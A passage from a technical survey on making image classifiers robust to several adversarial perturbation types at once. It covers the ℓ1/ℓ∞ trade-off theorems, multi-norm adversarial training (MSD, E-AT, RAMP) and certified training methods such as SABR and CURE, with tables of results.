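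In the new version the bin width is random too. Levine and Feizi mix narrow and wide bins so that two values differing by δ are separated with probability δ^p/α, for a chosen constant α. Small changes are now much more likely to move a value into a different bin than under the ℓ1 scheme, just as they count for more in the ℓp measure. The average scores then change by at most 1/α times the sum of the δ^p. Since stored images have only 256 possible levels per value, a finite set of bin arrangements can replace the random sampling, which makes the certificate deterministic. The experiments used 1000α arrangements per image, with α at most 18 in the main CIFAR-10 comparison.

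On CIFAR-10 with p = 1/3 and a radius of 720, which lets an attacker change eight pixel values from one extreme to the other, the new method certified 20.8% of the images, compared with 6.1% for ℓ1 certificates converted by the formula above. The new method's network also had higher clean accuracy, at 64.3% against 50.1%. On ImageNet, one model certified many images at a radius close to 80 for p = 1/2 and kept its clean accuracy above 50%.

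Levine and Feizi acknowledge that attacks bounded in this way had not yet appeared in practice, and they present their defence as a precaution. The defence does not extend to p above 1, because the probability of separating two values is always a concave function of their difference δ, and δ^p is concave only when p is at most 1.

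## Why robustness to one perturbation type can cost robustness to another

MMR-Universal gained certificates in several norms but lost some ℓ∞ robustness, and networks trained on attacks, without any proof, show a similar loss. This may happen because resisting different kinds of noise requires the classifier to rely on different properties of the image, because the network or the training set is too small, or because the training procedure misses good solutions that exist. Tramèr and Boneh proved that conflicting requirements alone can cause such a loss by constructing a classification problem in which no classifier resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise.

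### One strong feature and many weak ones

The problem, which they took over from Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of d + 1 numbers:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise;
x₁, …, x_d are independent and normal with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d.

The feature x₀ is strong because it identifies the class by itself whenever it is right. The other features are nearly useless individually but informative together. Their sum has mean yα√d and standard deviation √d, so its sign matches the class with probability Φ(α). With α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02, the sum has mean ±200 and standard deviation 100, and its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time.

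A classifier can use either source of information. With these numbers, the worst attacks have the following effect on its accuracy:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ noise of size 0.04 | ℓ1 noise of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | p₀ | p₀ | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

An ℓ∞ attacker can barely move x₀, but can push all 10,000 weak features by 0.04 each. That shifts their sum by 400, from around +200 to around −200. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 into −1, but can change the sum by only 2.

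Theorem 1 shows that if the ℓ∞ radius is 2η and the ℓ1 radius is 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 over the two attacks, and its error against their union is at least as high. A classifier that always answers "+1" matches this bound, because no attack changes its answer. Tramèr and Boneh call two such perturbation types mutually exclusive perturbations.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The first is an input of class +1 with 2η subtracted from every weak feature. Its strong feature, x₀, is unchanged, but its weak features now have exactly the distribution of class −1. The second is an input of class −1 with the sign of x₀ reversed, a change of 2 in the ℓ1 norm. The two attacked inputs have the same distribution but different correct labels, so a classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 1. The worst attacks in each ball do at least as much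 damage as these two.

### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Theorem 2 replaces the ℓ1 attacker with one who rotates or translates the input. Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a grid and let x₀ be normal with mean y and variance 1/α². The weak features all have the same distribution, so rearranging them has no effect, and a small rotation or translation can only move x₀ to one of N positions. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 7 × 7 = 49.

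A classifier can resist these moves by ignoring the N positions and reading the weak features everywhere else, but ℓ∞ noise then defeats it. If it relies on x₀ instead, it resists ℓ∞ noise, but a move may shift x₀ away from the position it reads. For ℓ∞ noise of size 2η, the theorem gives a lower bound of 1/2 − O(1/√N) on the average error over the two perturbation types. This bound approaches 1/2 as the number of positions available to the attacker grows.

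The argument from Theorem 1 works only if moving x₀ can make it look as if it pointed to the other class. The attacker does this in two steps. First, the attacker swaps x₀ with the feature at one of the N positions, chosen at random. One unusual value among N ordinary ones is hard to detect, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that the result differs from a grid of weak features only by a statistical distance of order 1/√N, whichever class x₀ pointed to. Second, the attacker undoes a swap as if the hidden feature had pointed to the opposite class, choosing at random but favouring values that would pass for such a feature. The input now looks almost exactly like one whose strong feature is reversed and whose weak features are unchanged. After both steps x₀ is still in one of N positions, so the attacker stays within the budget.

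The effect is already large for small numbers. With α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier has an error below 10% against the ℓ∞ attack and another does against the moves. But according to a numerical estimate, any single classifier has an average error across the two of at least about 42.5%.

### How far the theorems reach

Both theorems concern one constructed distribution, and the radii matter as much as the distribution. Tramèr and Boneh show this themselves in an appendix. They set α = 2 and p₀ ≈ 0.977, reduce the ℓ∞ radius from 2η to 1.5η, and even raise the ℓ1 radius from 2 to 3. Now a classifier with at most 35% error against the union exists (although an attacker who may blend the two types still forces an error of 50%). It computes the sign of

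3 · sign(x₀) + S, where S = (2/√d)(x₁ + … + x_d).

Without an attack, S has mean 4y and standard deviation 2. Among the inputs that end up with a positive x₀, those of class +1 under the ℓ∞ attack have S around 4 − 6 = −2, and those of class −1 under the ℓ1 attack have S around −4. The classifier's threshold is −3, between them. At the old radius of 2η, the ℓ∞ attack would have moved S for class +1 to −4 as well, making the classes indistinguishable.

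The theorems prove that a data distribution can force a trade-off, but not that the distribution of photographs does. At the radii that researchers usually choose, a person can still tell what most perturbed images show, which suggests that some classifier could be robust to all the perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh suggest only an analogy between their theoretical model and real networks, which may be vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that resemble the model's features.

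*TaFD* (2026) gives a local argument, less tied to one distribution, for ℓp noise and colour changes. To first order, the damage from ℓp noise is proportional to the size of the gradient of the classifier's score, so a robust classifier needs a small gradient. Robustness to colour changes requires the gradient to have no component along the colour directions. If colour helps separate the classes, a classifier that ignores it must rely more on the remaining directions, which increases the smallest gradient that achieves the required margin. This argument too depends on assumptions, mainly that the useful direction overlaps with colour.

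### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

To see whether real networks behave this way, Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several perturbation types. For each training image, they ran one attack per type. The "max" strategy trains on the adversarial example with the highest loss, and the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. With either strategy, the compute required grows in proportion to the number of types.

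They also needed a better ℓ1 attack, because the steepest step in the ℓ1 norm changes only one pixel, so PGD makes slow progress. Their attack, SLIDE, changes all the pixels with the largest gradients.

For comparison, they trained a specialist network for each perturbation type. If there were no trade-off, one network could match every specialist, and its accuracy against the union of all the types could at best equal the weakest specialist's accuracy. The radii were 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 ≈ 7.8 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 for ℓ∞, 10 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2 on MNIST. Rotations went up to 30° and translations up to three pixels.

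| Data and attacks | Optimum without a trade-off | "Avg" training | "Max" training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 59.4% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 71.0% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation-translation | 91.4% | 82.9% | 83.8% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 49.9% | 52.4% |

These are empirical robust accuracies on 1000 test images. Every network trained on several attacks was more accurate against the union of attacks than every network trained on only one, but none reached the optimum.

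A single network trained to resist two perturbation types can be less robust to one of them than a network trained for that type alone. Training for one norm did not reduce robustness to the other in absolute terms on CIFAR-10, where an ordinarily trained network had no robustness to ℓ1 attacks and training against ℓ∞ attacks raised it to 16.4%.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

The 19-point shortfall against the three norms on MNIST is by far the largest, which is odd because MNIST is the easiest dataset. Tramèr and Boneh traced part of it to gradient masking, where a network's gradients don't point a gradient-based attack in a useful direction, so the network looks more robust than it is.

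Most MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1. A network trained against ℓ∞ noise of size 0.3 learns first-layer filters that compute roughly a constant multiple of ReLU(x − 0.3). These filters defend very well against ℓ∞ noise, because it can raise a background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which leaves the filter's output at zero. But an ℓ1 perturbation of size 10 can turn ten background pixels white and activate the filters. PGD has trouble finding this attack because the filter is flat at x = 0, so the gradient doesn't indicate which pixels to change and PGD gets stuck.

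Gradient masking doesn't hinder attacks that use only the network's predictions. The ℓ∞ specialist kept 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack, more than the ℓ2 specialist's 74.7%, but only 14.0% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack. Masking can thus give a lower training loss than real robustness, and training on gradient-based attacks favors it. The networks trained on all three norms learned the same threshold filters. With "max" training, accuracy was 75.7% against ℓ2 PGD and 59.7% against the Boundary Attack.

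Tramèr and Boneh suggested two possible solutions: training on gradient-free attacks, which takes a lot of computation, or extending certified defences to several perturbation types. A certifier doesn't need a gradient. For example, if a pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, the interval for ReLU(x − 0.3) is [0, 0.7], which includes the jump that PGD misses. They also expected certified accuracies to be far below empirical ones, and the gap to widen with several perturbation types, so a trade-off measured with certificates would partly reflect the looseness of the bounds.

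### Multi steepest descent

Maini and colleagues kept to attacks and gradients but changed how training searches the union. In the "max" strategy, three attacks run separately and none makes use of what another has found. Multi steepest descent (MSD) merges them into one:

1. Start from the unaltered image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Make three trial steps from the current point. The ℓ∞ step moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself, and the ℓ1 step changes only a few pixels with the largest gradients.
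3. Project each trial point back onto the ball of its own norm.
4. Compute the loss at all three points, keep the one with the highest loss, and repeat from there.

The attack can switch norms between steps, for instance by first spreading a change over the whole image and later concentrating it. Its final point always lies in one of the three balls. The network trains on the result after 50 steps on CIFAR-10 or 100 on MNIST.

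On MNIST, with the same radii as before, MSD reached 58.4% accuracy against the union, compared with 42.1% for "max" and 34.9% for "avg". The MSD model also learned fewer threshold filters than the other two. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, MSD reached 47.0%, compared with 34.9% for "max" and 40.6% for "avg".

The older strategies were also hard to tune. In a search over step sizes on MNIST, only a tenth of the "max" networks got above 40%, whereas about 40% of the MSD networks got above 50%. Maini and colleagues got good results from "max" and "avg" only by training on balls that differed from those in the threat model, with an ℓ1 radius of 12 on MNIST and an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 on CIFAR-10.

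It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to MSD itself. In a comparison at Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 radii, MSD scored 63.2% against their 61.1%, which closes two of the five points between their result and the optimum. Croce and Hein later used both "max" and MSD to train a ResNet-18, the type of network Maini and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, at almost the same radii. "Max" scored 44.0% and MSD 43.9%. A carefully run "max" strategy therefore seems to be enough on CIFAR-10, though it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, while MSD takes twice as much.

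Measured robustness also depends on how strong the attacks are. The same MSD network for MNIST scored 65.2% under attacks modelled on Tramèr and Boneh's, and 58.4% under a larger set of attacks with ten random restarts.

### Fine-tuning a specialist

Croce and Hein's extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) trains only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. It uses one of the two attacks on each batch of images, so it takes about as much computation as training for a single norm. In fine-tuning, it chooses each attack with a probability proportional to the network's current error under that attack, so it trains more often on the norm against which the network is less robust.

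This is cheap enough for networks that nobody would want to retrain from scratch. Croce and Hein took a very large CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ∞, and fine-tuned it for three epochs (passes through the training data) with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12 for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1:

| Accuracy against | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 65.6% | 54.3% |
| ℓ2 | 66.9% | 78.2% |
| ℓ1 | 8.1% | 58.3% |
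| The union | 8.1% | 51.2% |

The union result was the best reported at the time, but ℓ∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, a single epoch was enough to produce the first networks robust to several norms. For the best of them, a vision transformer, accuracy against the union of radii 4/255, 2 and 255 rose from 2.7% to 26.7%, while ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 41.7% to 36.4%.

### RAMP

Jiang and Singh (2024) found in *RAMP* that a network trained for ℓ∞ robustness loses much of it after one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 examples. To try to prevent this, their method creates an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 adversarial example from each training image. If the network classifies the ℓ∞ example correctly, an extra loss term pulls its prediction for the ℓ1 example towards its prediction for the ℓ∞ example. This term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted class probabilities. The rest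 of the loss is the "max" strategy applied to these two norms.

When training from scratch, RAMP also includes a step meant to limit the loss of clean accuracy. In every epoch, it trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on adversarial ones, then compares the two updates layer by layer. It mixes part of the clean update into the adversarial one in layers where the two point in broadly the same direction, and discards the clean update in layers where they conflict.

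With the same three radii as Croce and Hein, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 44.6% ± 0.6 against the union with RAMP and 44.0% ± 0.7 with "max" training, a difference within the variation between runs. In fine-tuning, RAMP brought the WideResNet-70-16 to 53.3%, compared with 51.6% for E-AT on the same test images, and an ImageNet transformer to 29.1%, compared with 23.4%. Jiang and Singh did not run "max" on these large networks. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with both RAMP and "max" at two other sets of radii, RAMP was ahead by at most 0.3 points.

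One of those sets shows the limit of the convex hull argument. Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, far beyond the hull's 0.62, and trained from scratch. E-AT, which never trains on ℓ2 attacks, fell to 25.5% accuracy against the union, compared with 35.6% for "max" and 37.1% for RAMP.

### How much of the gap remains

The gap to the weakest specialist varies considerably with the network and the attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) covers a case that combines ℓ∞ noise with an attack outside the ℓp norms, StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values.

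| CIFAR-10 setting | Weakest specialist | Best union accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1, radii 4/255 and 7.8 | 66.2% | 63.2% (MSD) | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, ResNet-18 | 48.1% | 44.6% (RAMP) | 3.5 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, WideResNet-70-16 | 65.6% | 53.3% (RAMP) | 12.3 |
| ℓ∞ and StAdv | 51.4% | 42.0% (fine-tuning with "max") | 9.4 |

Part of each gap arises because different attacks succeed on different images, not because the model has lost robustness in any one norm. The optimum assumes that the images that fail under one attack include all those that fail under the others. The RAMP version of the WideResNet-70-16 has 54.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 53.3% against the union, so 1.4 points of its gap come from images that withstand the ℓ∞ attack but fail under another. The other 10.9 points are lost ℓ∞ robustness. For the ResNet-18, the two parts are 1.4 and 2.1 points.

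Later work has raised union accuracy on other datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input through selected subnetworks. It reached 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD, and 39.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.8% for MSD. Most published robust networks are still designed for one norm. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), ten models from the public leaderboard RobustBench are on average 23.5 points less accurate in the worst case over several norms than under ℓ∞ attacks.

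### Conflicting features, too little data or weak optimization

Weak optimization explains much of the MNIST result. Maini and colleagues changed the training attack and its tuning, which raised accuracy against the union of perturbation types by 16 points over their own "max" network. These changes could not have removed a conflict in the data.

Tramèr and Boneh give a neat example for CIFAR-10 as well. Rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges. A simple rule could therefore send images with black edges to the rotation specialist and all others to the ℓ∞ specialist. This would achieve the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, about 77%, yet "avg" training reached only 73.0%. The better solution existed and training did not find it. (The rule need not be optimal against the union, where the attacker picks the type that works on each image.)

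For ℓp noise on CIFAR-10, optimization explains less. "Max", MSD and RAMP search for attacks differently, but all reach about 44% accuracy on a ResNet-18. The algorithm that updates the weights does affect accuracy. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, trained this network on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks with the same data and radii and changed only the optimizer. Accuracy against the union of all three norms was 40.4% with stochastic gradient descent, 39.3% with Muon and 36.5% with AdamW. But AdamW also produced a worse ℓ∞ specialist, at 39.6% against 45.8% for gradient descent. The gap between specialist and union accuracy was therefore larger with the better optimizer, at 5.4 points for gradient descent and 3.1 for AdamW.

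The wide networks that Tramèr and Boneh used on CIFAR-10 were large enough to fit the training images, reaching 100% training accuracy with both strategies, but their robustness did not carry over to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized more because they found no features that resist both attacks. Similarly, Yan and colleagues found that union accuracy fell from 40.4% to 35.1% between the best and the last stage of training with gradient descent, while clean accuracy rose.

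More training data should help with this, and in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) larger training sets did lower the error under attacks in several norms. Whether data also narrows the gap to the specialists is another matter. Croce and Hein's fine-tuned networks point the other way:

| Network | ℓ∞ accuracy before E-AT | Union accuracy after E-AT | Difference in points |
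|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.9% | 43.4% | 7.5 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.6% | 46.2% | 10.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra data | 62.9% | 50.1% | 12.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 65.6% | 51.2% | 14.4 |

Larger networks and extra data improved robustness to the union of perturbation types, but they helped networks trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations more. Three epochs of fine-tuning may be too few to make a strong ℓ∞ network robust to the union. On a ResNet-18, fine-tuning with "max" ended about two points below full training, and RAMP's gains on the large networks show that those networks could do better than they did with E-AT.

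The evidence for conflicting features is strongest on MNIST, where one can inspect the features directly. The threshold filters there behave much like x₀, in that large changes to a few pixels can move them but small changes cannot. For photographs the evidence is indirect. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) limits how much an ℓ1 attack may change any single pixel value and looks for the tightest limit at which the attack keeps 95% of its success. Against an ℓ1-trained network, that limit was 32/255 for one standard attack. Against ℓ∞-trained transformers, the same attack kept 95% of its success only with no limit, as one would expect if these networks relied on features that only large changes can move. But for SLIDE the limit was 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and as low as 4/255 on ImageNet, so the pattern depends on the attack.

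The CIFAR-10 results best fit a conflict between features that networks learn from limited data, with some further loss in the large networks from short fine-tuning. This conflict is weaker than the one in Theorem 1, which no amount of data could remove. Distinguishing the two would require training large networks from scratch on the union with increasing amounts of data. Croce and Hein turned to fine-tuning because such training takes a lot of computation.

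## Training networks for certificates on a union of norm balls

Croce and Hein found on MNIST that adversarial training on several norms can produce a network that withstands most attacks but has no certificate for any image. Getting certificates usually requires training on a bound on the worst-case loss, and work on such bounds has concentrated on the ℓ∞ norm. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, covers only ℓ∞ and attributes this to a lack of effective deterministic methods for other norms, even on MNIST. Researchers had tested one ℓ2 method on networks with 192 hidden neurons, while the benchmark's network has more than ten million parameters.

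IBP takes a box as its input, and the smallest box that contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 lets every pixel value move by 0.5. Since pixel values lie between 0 and 1, every such box contains the uniform grey image whose values are all 0.5. If IBP certified a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog on their boxes, the network would have to classify the grey image as both. So IBP on the whole box can certify images of at most one class, however good the network is. The ℓ2 balls themselves don't cause this conflict. On CIFAR-10, for example, a picture whose values all differ from 0.5 by 0.25 is at an ℓ2 distance of about 14 from the grey image, far more than the radius of 0.5.

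A certifier can avoid part of this loss by computing the first layer's bounds exactly. Over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, a weighted sum of the pixels with weights w changes by at most ε‖w‖₂, whereas the box bound is ε‖w‖₁, which can be 55 times as large on CIFAR-10. From the second layer on, the certifier goes back to using box bounds.

CURE (Jiang et al., posted in 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) avoids the problem by not bounding the whole ball during training. It builds on SABR, an ℓ∞ method.

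### Small boxes around adversarial points

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, observed that a network can become certifiable on a whole ball even if training bounds only a small part of it, provided that this part contains the most harmful inputs. For an image x and an ℓ∞ radius ε, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions) works as follows:

1. Choose a fraction λ between 0 and 1, and set the half-width of a small box to τ = λε.
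2. Run a PGD attack in the full ball and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. If necessary, move this point back into the ball of radius ε − τ, so that a box of half-width τ around it stays inside the original ball.
4. Push the small box through the network with IBP, and train on the resulting bound on the loss.

With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, for example, the box has a half-width of 0.02 and its centre can differ from the original image by up to 0.08 in each pixel. As λ approaches zero, the box shrinks to a point and SABR becomes adversarial training. At λ = 1, SABR is ordinary IBP training on the full ball.

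The bound in step 4 is valid for the small box but not for the whole ball, which may contain a worse input outside the box. SABR therefore does not certify robustness on the ball during training. A separate verifier computes the certificates for the whole ball afterwards. Müller and colleagues used MN-BaB, which replaces boxes with more flexible polyhedra and, where the result is too loose, splits the problem into cases by whether a given ReLU is on or off.

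A small box helps because the looseness of IBP grows faster than the box. In the networks that Müller and colleagues measured, most linear layers multiplied the width of a box by between 10 and 100. ReLU layers can also make the output width grow more than proportionally with the input width. For example, if a neuron's input is centred at −1 and can vary by 0.5 in either direction, it stays between −1.5 and −0.5, so the output is always zero. If the input can vary by 2, it ranges from −3 to 1, and the output ranges from 0 to 1. Müller and colleagues proved that this faster growth holds for the average output width when more neurons are off than on, in a suitable sense.

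This uncertainty affects what the network learns. The training loss depends roughly on how far the wrong class is ahead at the centre of the box plus how much the bounds widen that difference. If the widening is the larger term, training mostly reduces it, for instance by keeping neurons off, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, 26% of the neurons were on for a typical image in an IBP network, compared with 36% in a SABR network and 37% in an adversarially trained one.

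Neurons that may be either on or off within the ball make verification hardest. These made up 1.2% of the neurons in the IBP network, 3.7% in the SABR network and 65.5% in the adversarially trained network. SABR keeps most of what makes IBP networks easy to verify, but it needs a precise verifier. When Müller and colleagues reduced λ, the share of images that plain IBP could certify fell quickly, while the share that MN-BaB certified rose at first.

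| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | SABR, clean | SABR, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 66.8% | 52.9% | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.0% | 52.4% | 35.1% |

At the larger radius, SABR improved clean accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy. All these certificates are for ℓ∞.

### CURE's losses

CURE uses the SABR loss for ℓ∞ and a variant of it for ℓ2. In the variant, PGD searches the ℓ2 ball, and IBP propagates a small box around the point PGD finds, as in SABR. Because the box is small, it no longer reaches the grey image.

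A box fits the ℓ2 ball less closely than the ℓ∞ ball. With 3072 pixel values, the corners of a box of half-width τ are at an ℓ2 distance of about 55τ from its centre. A half-width of 0.01 puts them 0.55 away, which is already more than an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The loss can therefore penalise the network for inputs that the attacker isn't allowed to submit. The certificates remain valid because the verifier later checks the actual ball, but training may be stricter than necessary.

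Write L∞ and L₂ for the two losses on a training image. Jiang and colleagues combine them in three ways:

| Version | Loss on each image |
|---|---|
| CURE-Joint | a weighted sum of L∞ and L₂ |
| CURE-Max | the larger of L∞ and L₂ |
| CURE-Random | L∞ or L₂, assigned at random |

If L∞ is 1.2 and L₂ is 0.4, CURE-Joint with equal weights gives a loss of 0.8 and CURE-Max gives 1.2. CURE-Joint and CURE-Max correspond to Tramèr and Boneh's "avg" and "max" strategies, but use bounds in place of attacked images. Both CURE methods need two attacks and two propagations per image. CURE-Random needs one of each, similar to how E-AT saves time by using one attack per batch.

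Training uses no separate loss for the ℓ1 ball, and one is hardly necessary at the radii Jiang and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1. A perturbation r in the ℓ1 ball satisfies ‖r‖₂² ≤ ‖r‖₁‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖∞, so it can leave the ℓ2 ball only if it changes some pixel value by more than 0.25. The network they trained for ℓ2 alone had more certificates in ℓ1 than in ℓ2.

### Union error and alignment error

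To improve on these losses, Jiang and colleagues split the union error into two parts. Take two norms, q and r. An input counts as an error for the union if it fails under q, or if it is robust under q but fails under r. No input belongs to both groups, so

union error = error under q + share of inputs robust under q but not under r.

The last term is the alignment error. It is zero when every input that withstands the attacks in q also withstands those in r.

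At radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 1.0, the CIFAR-10 network trained for ℓ∞ alone had no union certificate on 96.5% of the images. It lacked an ℓ∞ certificate on 63.7% of the images. On a further 32.8%, it had a certificate for ℓ∞, the harder norm, but lacked one for ℓ2, ℓ1 or both. Bound alignment is meant to recover this second group.

Bound alignment is an extra loss term. It selects the training images that are certified for q, takes the network's worst-case scores under q and under r, and converts each set of scores into class probabilities, P_q and P_r. For each selected image it then adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence

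Σₖ P_q(k) · log(P_q(k) / P_r(k)),

where k runs over the classes, and it averages the result over the selected images. Suppose there are two classes and the bounds give the correct one a probability of 0.8 under q but only 0.4 under r. The divergence is 0.8 log 2 + 0.2 log(1/3) ≈ 0.33. If training raises the 0.4 to 0.7, the divergence falls to about 0.03. RAMP has a similar term, but it compares predictions at two adversarial examples, whereas CURE compares bounds.

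Restricting the term to certified images makes sense because bounds that already fail are not worth copying. During training, "certified" can only mean that the small-box bounds put the correct class ahead, because running a full verifier on every batch would take far too long.

The theory behind this restriction has a gap. The last inequality in Jiang and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 replaces the inputs that are robust under the first norm with those certified for it, but an input can be robust without being certified. Suppose 40% of the inputs are robust under ℓ∞ and the verifier can certify 30%. The certified inputs all withstand ℓ2 attacks, but the 10% that are robust under ℓ∞ and uncertified do not. The true union error is then 60% + 10% = 70%. An alignment error computed on the certified inputs alone is zero, which would suggest a union error of at most 60%.

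Using certificates throughout repairs the argument. In the example, 70% of the inputs have no ℓ∞ certificate, and if the other 30% are also certified for ℓ2, the uncertified share for the union is 70%. The uncertified share is always an upper bound on the true union error. The gap therefore affects what the theorem proves about robustness, but not the training method or the reported certificates, which come from the verifier.

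### Clean updates and fine-tuning

CURE also uses RAMP's gradient projection, which mixes the non-conflicting part of a clean update into the robust one. In CURE, the robust update comes from certified training. The aim is to improve union robustness, based on the view that features learned from clean images can also help with certificates.

There is some evidence that SABR makes this easier. Müller and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the certified and ordinary losses, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the similarity was 0.81 for a SABR network with a small λ and 0.56 for an IBP network. With plain IBP, more of the ordinary update presumably conflicts with the certified one.

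CURE-Scratch trains a new network with bound alignment and gradient projection. CURE-Finetune starts from a network that already has certificates for one norm and continues training it for the union. This is the certified equivalent of E-AT, which uses adversarial training.

### Results

Jiang and colleagues used 1000 test images for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, but only 170 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. At the larger CIFAR-10 radii, 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1, the results were:

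| Training | Union certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 0% |
| CURE without bound alignment or gradient projection | 16.8% |
| With bound alignment | 23.6% |
| With both (CURE-Scratch) | 26.3% |
| CURE-Finetune | 29.3% |

Training on both norms accounts for about half of the improvement over the ℓ∞ specialist. Bound alignment adds 6.8 points and gradient projection another 2.7. With 1000 images, a figure near 26% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which the gain from bound alignment clearly exceeds. The gain from gradient projection is less certain, although comparing both networks on the same images removes some of the sampling error.

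CURE's gains over ℓ∞ training are 32.0 percentage points on MNIST, 25.8 on CIFAR-10 (29.3 − 3.5) and 10.6 on TinyImageNet, though the published abstract words these figures as if they were the accuracies CURE reached. The TinyImageNet gain comes from CURE-Random, the simplest of the losses and the one that needs the least computation, so it is not evidence for bound alignment or gradient projection. It also amounts to just 18 of the 170 images.

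At smaller radii the gain almost disappears. On CIFAR-10 with radii of 2/255, 0.25 and 0.5, ℓ∞ training alone reached a union certified accuracy of 60.3%, and the best version of CURE reached 61.2%. The ℓ∞ ball is the binding constraint here. Union certified accuracy can't exceed ℓ∞ certified accuracy, and Müller and colleagues' network, trained only for ℓ∞, had ℓ∞ certificates for 62.8% of the full test set at this radius. Nearly every image with an ℓ∞ certificate evidently had the other two as well, so there was almost no alignment error to remove.

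The absolute size of the ℓ2 ball seems to matter more than its size relative to the ℓ∞ ball in explaining why the two settings differ so much. The ℓ2 radius is 32 times the ℓ∞ radius in the smaller setting and 16 times in the larger one. If this ratio explained the difference, ℓ∞ training would cover less of the union in the smaller setting, but it covers more. It is worth checking the ℓ2 and ℓ1 certificates of an ordinary ℓ∞ network before training a new one for the union.

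### The trade-off in certificates

These results can also be compared with the trade-offs that researchers have measured with attacks. Among the networks trained for a single norm at the larger CIFAR-10 radii, the ℓ∞ network has the lowest certified accuracy in its own norm, 36.3%. If covering the other norms did not lower certified accuracy, one network could reach 36.3% for the union. CURE-Finetune falls 7.0 points short of this, and CURE-Scratch falls 10.0 points short.

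For the ResNet-18 networks trained on attacks, the corresponding gap was 3.5 points, from 48.1% to 44.6%. As a proportion of the specialist's accuracy, the certified gap is 19% and the empirical gap is 7%. The certified gap is larger even though its threat model is easier, with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 radii but an ℓ1 radius of 1 instead of 12. This agrees with Tramèr and Boneh's expectation that certificates would fall further behind with several perturbation types. However, this is a single comparison between different architectures, and the very large network that RAMP fine-tuned also lost 19% of its specialist accuracy.

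When a network loses an ℓ∞ certificate after training for the union, it may have become vulnerable to ℓ∞ noise, or it may still be robust but have looser bounds. The certified figures also don't distinguish between these cases. The ℓ2 loss trains the network to be certifiable on boxes in places where the ℓ∞ loss would not have put them, so some of the lost certificates may be due to looser bounds rather than a conflict between features.

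CURE also lowers clean accuracy further than certified training for a single norm already does. Müller and colleagues' SABR network for 8/255 classified only 52.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Changing a few of a method's settings can often raise its certified accuracy while lowering its clean accuracy, and CURE has more of these settings than SABR: a box size for each norm, the weight of the alignment term and the share of the clean update.

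Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that comparisons of certified training methods should cover the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. This would mean tuning many networks for each method with the same budget and plotting the Pareto front, which consists of the networks that no other network beats on both measures. A method is better where its front lies further out. CURE's large gains at 8/255 would probably survive such a comparison, because 3.5% leaves so much room for improvement. But where versions of CURE differ by only one to three percentage points, one can't tell from single networks whether a version is better or only elsewhere on the same front.

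### Was CURE the first?

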